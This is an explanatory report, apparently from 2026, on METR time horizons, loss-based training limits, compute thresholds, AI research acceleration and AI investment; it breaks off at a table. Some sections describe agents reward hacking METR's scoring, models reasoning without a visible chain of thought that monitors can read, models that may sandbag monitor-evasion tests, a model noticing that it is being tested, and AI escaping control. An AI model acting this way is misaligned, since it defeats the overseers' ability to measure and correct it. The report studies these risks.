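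Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). That is much faster than the trend METR announced in 2025, but somewhat slower than the doubling every 89 days that METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The November figures therefore support a continued fast trend, but not a further speed-up.

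The level is roughly consistent with that pace. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on version 1.1. Going from there to a 40-hour week takes nearly three doublings, or a little over ten months at 3.6 months each. The tasks changed in between, so this is only a loose check.

The update also tested models' judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of their proposals useful. The models also had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

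A program can check the answers to the main time-horizon tasks. But it may take months to find out whether a researcher chose a good direction, so such choices are hard to score in a training run or a benchmark. A model's time horizon could double several times while the model remained poor at making them.

### How firm the numbers are

Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

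The newsletter Understanding AI explains why METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is so uncertain. To measure a model's ability, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little left with which to set an upper limit on its ability. David Rein of METR stressed that the group means it literally when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

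In a METR research note of March 2026, Alexander Barry examined how much the results depend on METR's choices. He considers the selection of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. METR keeps most of its more than 200 tasks private, and when Barry left out the public ones, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from five public tasks in machine-learning research, on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are legitimate.

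The shape of the curve also causes a problem, because METR's formula predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but models do occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

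METR had also made a mistake in fitting the curves. Correcting it in early March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. All these changes mostly stay within the published intervals, but partly because the intervals are so wide.

Human times are uncertain too. Barry calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many whose times are too long, because overestimating a task's length moves it toward the top of the range. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of the best models by about 30%, although Barry can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1, so most of the longest times are estimates.

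METR counts only successful human attempts, which causes an error in the opposite direction. If half the people give up on a task, the times of those who finished understate how hard it is. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28 to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times also widens the intervals by 14%. His doubling times hardly changed in any of these analyses, but he could not test one possible bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest. Recent models, whose estimates depend most on hard tasks, would then have longer horizons than the chart shows, and true growth would be faster. He has asked METR for the data to check.

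Fithian and Nguyen tested a more basic assumption, that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. They fitted a curve instead of a straight line, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and checked its predictions on held-out tasks. The curve was more accurate than the line on all 12 measures. Its main feature is a nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Using the curve substantially changes the estimates for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, but has little effect on those for the strongest systems.

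Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth, and their analysis also gives a reason to trust the overall trend. Besides a horizon, their statistical model estimates each system's general ability on the tasks, which is not measured in units of time. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the two nearly matched. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of improving ability at software tasks even where the horizons it shows in minutes are wrong.

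They are more cautious about longer tasks. There is no reason for the relation between human time and difficulty to stay roughly straight beyond a day. If it flattens again there, a small improvement could raise a model's horizon from two days to two weeks. If it gets steeper, a large improvement might barely lengthen the horizon. METR's usual curve would not show either change, so a week-long horizon is harder to interpret than an hour-long one, even if METR has measured it well.

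Outside software, the time a task takes humans can be a much weaker predictor of whether AI succeeds at it. METR found a low correlation between the two in video understanding, and other researchers found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means very little for tasks where human time does not predict AI success.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that even the software horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in real work. He gets his ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google by estimating a model's METR horizon from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then dividing that horizon by the company's own figure for real work.

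Naam's reconstruction of the best performance anywhere on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply an 80% horizon on real work of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. In his comparison, *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, is off by factors of 111 and 114.

The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairest of these, because they match each company's figure to the model the company was using. The larger ratios also include the difference between that model and the best model in the world.

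Another set of figures makes the 12 minutes plausible. In OpenAI's own data, released in November in *Research acceleration* (2026), AI agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If the success rate is 46% on a three-hour task and 80% on a 12-minute one, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours and a slope just under 0.6, much like the slope for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes on real work is therefore compatible with success on nearly half of much longer tasks.

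METR's latest result suggests a somewhat smaller gap than Naam's. If GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its slope is also about 0.6, its 80% horizon is about 4 hours, or 20 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At the 50% level, the gap is about 17-fold. Both calculations assume that METR's and OpenAI's figures describe similar models. They are still consistent with Naam's main finding that horizons on real work are many times shorter than those on METR's tasks.

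Task length is also a crude guide to what agents can do in a company. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). In September, an earlier OpenAI post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that can do some tasks of that length may still be reliable only on very short ones.

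A large gap would not surprise METR. It has warned that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do worse on messy tasks. Their performance also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic test. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, and a factor of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it. His figures are stronger evidence against reading the chart as a forecast for ordinary jobs than against METR's measurements.

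One of three objections covered in an addendum to Naam's article is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong measure for the comparison. Converting index scores to time horizons adds uncertainty, because models with the same score can differ in software ability. But the gap is still about 20-fold when METR's reported horizon for Astra is used instead, so the index is unlikely to account for most of the gap.

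Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published comparable figures. Anthropic's best public model was level with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index in October, which makes a 30-fold lead on real work unlikely. An unreleased model could be further ahead, but outsiders can't check whether one is.

A stronger objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that does not exist or to make a bad idea work. METR's tasks, by contrast, have passed its quality checks, and people have completed most of them. Impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Suppose that 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With *h* = 12 hours and *β* = 0.6, the 80%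 horizon falls from 1.2 hours to 7 minutes, while the 50% horizon falls only from 12 hours to 6.6.

A modest share of impossible tasks could explain a tenfold gap at 80%, but not the 17-fold gap at 50% that the 46% success rate roughly implies. Impossible tasks probably account for some of Naam's ratios, and the messiness of real work for much of the rest.

The dispute over growth matters more for forecasts than the dispute over levels. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If real-work horizons also double every 3.6 months, they are about 18 months behind the chart and will reach its present level in 2028, giving people worried about AI risk that much more time. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. At 3.6 months per doubling, it should have slightly more than doubled. If it keeps growing more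 slowly, the delay will lengthen.

A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten every measured horizon by the same factor, so it would not explain slow growth, but a change in the work might. OpenAI's September post describes agents taking on increasingly complex tasks and succeeding at them more often. If researchers give agents harder three-hour tasks as the agents improve, their success rate on three-hour tasks can stay flat while their ability rises. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Four months at one company is also a short record for inferring a growth rate. Naam has good evidence that the chart's levels do not apply to real work, but much less evidence that its growth rate doesn't.

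### Autonomy, AI research and cheating

The time horizon is more relevant to risk than most benchmark scores because it bears on how much an AI can do on its own. An agent that can only do ten-minute tasks needs a person to plan the work, join the pieces and notice when something has gone wrong. One that can do week-long tasks needs much less help. That is useful to a company, but it would also be useful to a criminal who wants to break into a network and lacks the skill or the staff. METR's emphasis on software and cybersecurity makes the time horizon a weaker measure of general ability but more useful for judging this kind of risk.

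How reliable the agent must be depends on the harm. An attacker who can try many targets and loses little by failing may be content with 50% or less. At the 30% that the earlier example gives for 48-hour tasks, three independent attempts would succeed at least once 66% of the time. In practice, retrying helps less. Fithian and Nguyen found that a system either passed or failed all its attempts at a task in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Many failures are therefore on tasks the system can't do even with another attempt. But one mistake could expose an AI system that tried to escape human control, so an 80% or 99% horizon is more relevant to that risk than the 50% figure on the famous chart.

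Horizons are also evidence about whether AI could automate AI research, because METR's tasks include training models and improving their code. Many people fear that a system able to do all of this work would speed up the development of its successors. But a research project also involves deciding what to try and whether to trust a result, and faster coding does little to speed up those decisions. OpenAI says its people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work. METR's results on judgement therefore matter at least as much here as another doubling of the horizon. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also drew on evidence from inside the company.

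A time horizon doesn't measure propensities or safeguards. METR tells an agent what to do and records whether it succeeds. An agent that would attack a network only when instructed can have the same horizon as one that would do so unprompted. A model whose developer monitors every session can also have the same horizon as one that anyone can download and run unsupervised.

In METR's tests, agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with software and by hand, and its reviewers decide whether to change the scores. This is the right way to measure capability, since a faked success is no evidence that the agent can do the work. But it also means the chart doesn't show the cheating, so a model that cheats often can appear at the same height as one that never does.

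## Measures taken inside the laboratories, proposed as limits on development

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have imposed duties on developers that train a model with more than a set amount of computation, or compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers also agree on limits for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Rough numbers are good enough for many arguments about AI risk, but a limit needs more precise ones because a developer may gain or lose a lot of money depending on which side of it they fall.

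### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, partly on the basis of benchmark results, but the Act sets no score that automatically leads to designation.

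California's SB 53 has a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 FLOP. A developer that releases a new model above it must publish a report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Neither law requires a developer to stop training at the threshold.

Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can work it out before training starts, from two numbers it already knows. A common approximation is

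training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. A model with 300 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold and about a quarter of the Californian one. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, and a high threshold spares small companies and universities.

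Compute thresholds become less effective as developers learn to get more capability from the same compute. If efficiency tripled every year (an invented rate), a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. Something like this has already happened. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, many of them far less. These include models that were the most capable in the world when they came out. Since June, Anthropic has wanted the American thresholds lowered to 10^25.

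SB 53 still applies to any company that has ever trained a model above the compute threshold. But the company's duty to report on each new model depends on that model's own compute, so the strongest models may be exempt.

### What pretraining loss measures

Developers usually train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text and code. Pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error at the end of this stage. In the second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results.

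Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each correct next word, takes the negative natural logarithm and averages the results. With invented probabilities for two models, and each word counted as one token, it looks like this:

| Correct next token | Model A's probability | Model A's error | Model B's probability | Model B's error |
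|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 4% | 3.22 | 8% | 2.53 |
| Average (the loss) | | 2.07 | | 1.55 |

Model B has the lower loss, so it predicts better. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is about 7.9 for A and 4.7 for B. Model A's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among about eight equally likely tokens, and B's as a choice among fewer than five. People often use "perplexity" loosely to mean the loss itself.

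A good predictor is also a good compressor, because data the model expects can be stored in short codes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what modern AI can do comes from training better compressors, and that other methods mainly use the intelligence that this training produces.

### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI measures loss on code from its own private codebase, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and an unreleased model from November has reached 0.732. Code that compresses to 100 megabytes using GPT-3.5's predictions would compress to about 77 megabytes using Astra's.

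Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He says he does not know what they will be and that perhaps nobody is testing for them yet. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in that range before anyone uses them. He also proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone.

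The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is extrapolated from recent models. It happens to include 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, where the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss, but there is no known reason for new abilities to appear there. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities.

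Loss does have an advantage here over an ordinary benchmark, because almost any knowledge or skill can help a model predict some piece of text, whereas a benchmark covers only the abilities that somebody thought to test. A developer can also measure loss before RL begins, and so before the model has learned to act on its own over many steps.

Pachocki had given a more specific reason for concern in September, in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He describes how OpenAI relies on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. But as pretraining improves, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor sees less of the thinking behind an action. Loss is therefore plausibly connected to danger, even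 if nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do.

Pachocki gave no value for the first limit. His example of a milestone was "a successor to CoT monitors", but he gave no test for whether the successor works. Several OpenAI employees said soon afterwards that the company was not yet making a specific proposal.

### Loss per token

Losses from different companies' models aren't directly comparable. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so Anthropic's loss per token is lower.

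Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000. One developer's model splits the passage into 1,250 tokens, so its loss per token is 0.8. The other's splits it into 2,000, so its loss is 0.5. If developers had to stop once loss fell below 0.7, only the second would have to stop. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead gives both models the same loss.

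In reply to Manheim's point, OpenAI employees said that such an adjustment was easy. It is, but the companies also measure loss on different text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 on Anthropic's data and Astra has a loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's, and nobody can tell from those two numbers which model predicts better. A fair comparison would need a common text that neither company had trained on. Someone would then have to keep it secret, which is harder for a text that several rivals use than for a company's own code.

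### Did progress speed up in 2026?

Two days after Pachocki's post, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which used OpenAI's data to fit two straight lines to the losses of its released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times.

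At the faster rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.732 in November to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the old rate, reaching those levels would take about 17 and 28 months. Developers might have until early spring to agree on a first limit if the faster rate continues, and much longer if it was temporary.

Part of the contrast comes from how slowly OpenAI's loss fell before 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-5.2's loss was barely lower than that of GPT-4, which is almost three years older. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. When it improved its pretraining again, the new trend looked steep compared with the nearly flat one before it.

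Some of the break may also be an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and if it did not adjust for this, the newer method's longer tokens could have hidden some earlier progress. OpenAI has also said that its held-out data is limited. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that newer models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found evidence against Ord's explanation. He measured the losses of 19 models with publicly available weights on web text, code and miscellaneous material, and the three sets of losses agreed closely.

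Anthropic's figures show a weaker version of the same change. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, so the loss has fallen about twice as fast since April, at about 0.043 a year. The change is smaller among Anthropic's released models.

If models suddenly got much better at prediction, their scores on other tests should have started rising faster too. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index shows a change in trend at that time. In a research note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Megan Kinniment and two METR colleagues suggest an explanation. Models differ both in how well they predict one token and in how well they use many tokens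 to work through a problem. Loss depends only on the first ability, while the indices depend on both because they let models write as much as they need.

This would fit OpenAI's history. Between 2023 and 2025 its models mostly got better at using long outputs, and in 2026 they got better at prediction, so the combined scores could rise steadily throughout. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a type of publication it reviews less than its reports. If it is correct, OpenAI's curve reflects a real change in pretraining but isn't evidence that AI as a whole began improving seven times faster.

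### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the losses of Anthropic's models for the first time and agreed that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

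The simplest is that loss misses everything a model gains from RL. Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index. 机器之心 gives these figures, in which losses are comparable only within each company:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
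| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost identical losses, but they differ by 22 points on Epoch AI's public scale, more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 do. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov's study gives an idea of how much progress would continue under such a limit. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). A cap on loss would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would also put more money and people into RL,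 so the real slowdown might be smaller.

Halving the speed could still be worthwhile because it would double the time available for work on monitoring. Unlike a compute threshold, it would also remain effective when developers found more efficient ways to pretrain.

Kaplan's next objection is Goodhart's law. Developers who want to look strong have reasons to inflate benchmark scores, but under a cap on loss they would want their models to look weak. Near the end of pretraining, developers normally shrink the steps by which the model learns, which lowers its loss. They could easily keep the measured loss higher by changing that schedule, training partly towards a different objective or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format, and the finished product might be just as good. Ivanov mentions the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on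 ordinary text however capable it is otherwise.

Customers don't choose a model by its pretraining loss, so a company isn't harmed when that number gets worse. To lower its score on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or deceive the testers. Manheim thinks loss is still harder to distort than most alternatives unless a developer sabotages it deliberately. That may be true when companies use loss for their own research, but a rule that makes them stop training once loss falls too low would give them a reason to sabotage it.

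The last objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous, because developers would start from weaker models and compensate with much more RL. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If one of them rewards the wrong thing, heavy training can teach a model to raise its score by any means. Kaplan believes a strongly pretrained model is more likely to learn the intended values and apply them in new situations.

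His evidence is a set of automated tests on four Claude models that Anthropic took through the second stage at about the same time. A higher score means more misaligned behaviour:

| Model, from weakest to strongest pretraining | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores fall in the expected order, but four models from one company are thin evidence. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and adds that Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. The comparison also doesn't test his main claim, since none of the four models combined weak pretraining with unusually heavy RL.

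Pachocki worries about the opposite danger, that strong pretraining lets models think without leaving a written trace. Kaplan accepts that this happens but replies that pretraining also improves the AI systems that monitor other models. The main question between the two men is whether the monitors can keep up, and neither has published a measurement that settles it. A developer would need to know how often monitors catch misbehaviour as both the monitor and the monitored model get stronger.

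### Research acceleration at Anthropic

Pachocki and Kaplan both want to prevent AI from taking over its own development unsupervised, and that process can be measured more directly. METR's November study of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt to do so yet. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR, which took no payment, spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff numbers and AI use.

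METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by an increase of 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4.

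METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the causes add together, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. Hiring may have mattered, since one researcher said it was probably the biggest factor.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run, and then find that the idea was bad.

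*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) gives another explanation for the doubling, which is that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from RL that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress also became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale RL, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025.

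The difference matters for forecasts because if AI is speeding up its own development, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, as Cotra assumes, while a late gain from RL would happen only once. METR partly agrees with nostalgebraist. It thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and it says an unusually slow period before then could exaggerate the change. It attributes most of the speed-up to AI only by October 2026. Anthropic's redactions hide most of METR's key evidence, and the published numbers are compatible with both explanations.

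Anthropic's safety policy already uses this measure as a trigger, with an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In August the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version of the same document, the company's central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. When an estimate is this uncertain and only the company makes it, the company also decides whether the threshold applies.

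In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that developers could publish as a partial remedy: how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how developers divide their compute. Anthropic has released its own first figures and plans to have outside evaluators check them.

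The measure of oversight fills the biggest gap, which is the shortage of public indicators for safeguards. A rising share of AI-led research is harder to interpret, for the reason Narayanan gave about automated tasks and faster progress. Outside checking of compute has had a poor start. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to examine how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, and that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

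### Choosing a trigger

Compute remains the easiest of these measures to compare between companies, because a FLOP is the same everywhere. It is also fairly hard to fake at scale, since a big training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But compute becomes a weaker indicator of danger as efficiency improves. Kaplan expects that a developer may be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without a single training run above 10^26 FLOP. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. A limit on a company's total compute would cover those uses, which a per-model threshold can miss.

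In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers compute caps for a related reason. Under a limit on finished models, researchers can keep discovering better methods, and capabilities could jump when the limit lifts or someone steals those methods. A cap on compute would also slow the research.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores after RL, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research and how many people remain involved. With several measures, a developer cannot escape a limit by making one number look worse, unless all of them must agree before a pause. In that case, the developer only has to manipulate the easiest one. If any single measure can trigger a pause, there will be more false alarms.

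Testing whether a model can evade monitors is also more clearly connected to harm than the other measures. If a model can complete a forbidden task without its monitor detecting it, the safeguard has failed, whatever the model's loss or compute. But a model that recognises the test may deliberately underperform.

To address the danger Pachocki and Kaplan have in mind, a trigger must also take effect before a model's release, because employees may use the model to build its successor long before the public sees it. In November, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. Both companies have promised to let embedded outside evaluators examine their work. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for AI research.

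None of these measures determines when development may resume. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that further development is safe, or will soon learn how. Pachocki's condition of better monitoring would need its own test. Developers would have to agree on the pass mark before they reach the limit, because after that they would have a reason to want an easy one.

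## Investment and computing power

Training a large AI model takes chips, buildings and electricity that cost billions of dollars, so company accounts are useful evidence about where AI is going. People use this evidence in two arguments. The first is that money buys compute and compute makes models more capable, so current spending helps to forecast how capable future models will be. The second is that investors would hardly commit such sums unless they expected AI to transform the world, so everyone else should expect it too.

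### What the totals include

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts global corporate investment in AI in 2025 at $581.7 billion, 130% more than in 2024. The total combines private funding of AI companies, mergers and acquisitions, purchases of minority stakes, and public share offerings. Acquisitions account for $214.4 billion. That money mostly goes to the acquired companies' previous owners, and the sale itself doesn't give the companies more chips.

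Capital spending is the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 forecasts of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that the yearly total is nearly three times that of two years ago. Amazon's figure also covers warehouses, so not all of this spending is for AI.

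Spending on chips alone is much lower. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates total about $196 billion for 2025. The estimates exclude networking and data centre construction, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

| What is counted | Total |
|---|---|
| All corporate AI investment, 2025 | $582 billion |
| The same without acquisitions | $367 billion |
| Private funding only, 2025 | $345 billion |
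| AI chips only, 2025 | about $196 billion |
| All capital spending by four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion |

Adding these rows together would count some money several times. If an investor gives OpenAI a billion dollars, OpenAI may pay it to a cloud company, which spends it on chips. The same billion then appears as private funding, capital spending and chip sales.

Announcements also overlap. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced Stargate, a plan to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. In September OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing capacity for Stargate. Adding the two headline figures could give a total of $800 billion, which would count some of the same spending twice. Announcements also cover different periods. Al-Eqtisadiah's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات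 دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that five companies have committed more than $3 trillion, but this total combines near-term spending with pledges that run for decades.

The AI Index also leaves out a lot of Chinese investment because it does not count state funds. By one estimate, these funds put $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The index records $12.4 billion of private investment in China in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States.

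### From money to compute

Forecasters who treat spending as an input care most about how much compute it buys. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of simple operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A Google chip that does 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 H100s.

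The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

Growth in compute has two sources, because buyers can spend more money or get more computation for each dollar:

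growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in computation per dollar

Epoch AI's data on chip prices make it possible to separate growth in spending from gains in performance per dollar. Spending rose from about $39 billion in 2023 to $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

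| | Spending | Performance per dollar | Compute sold |
|---|---|---|---|
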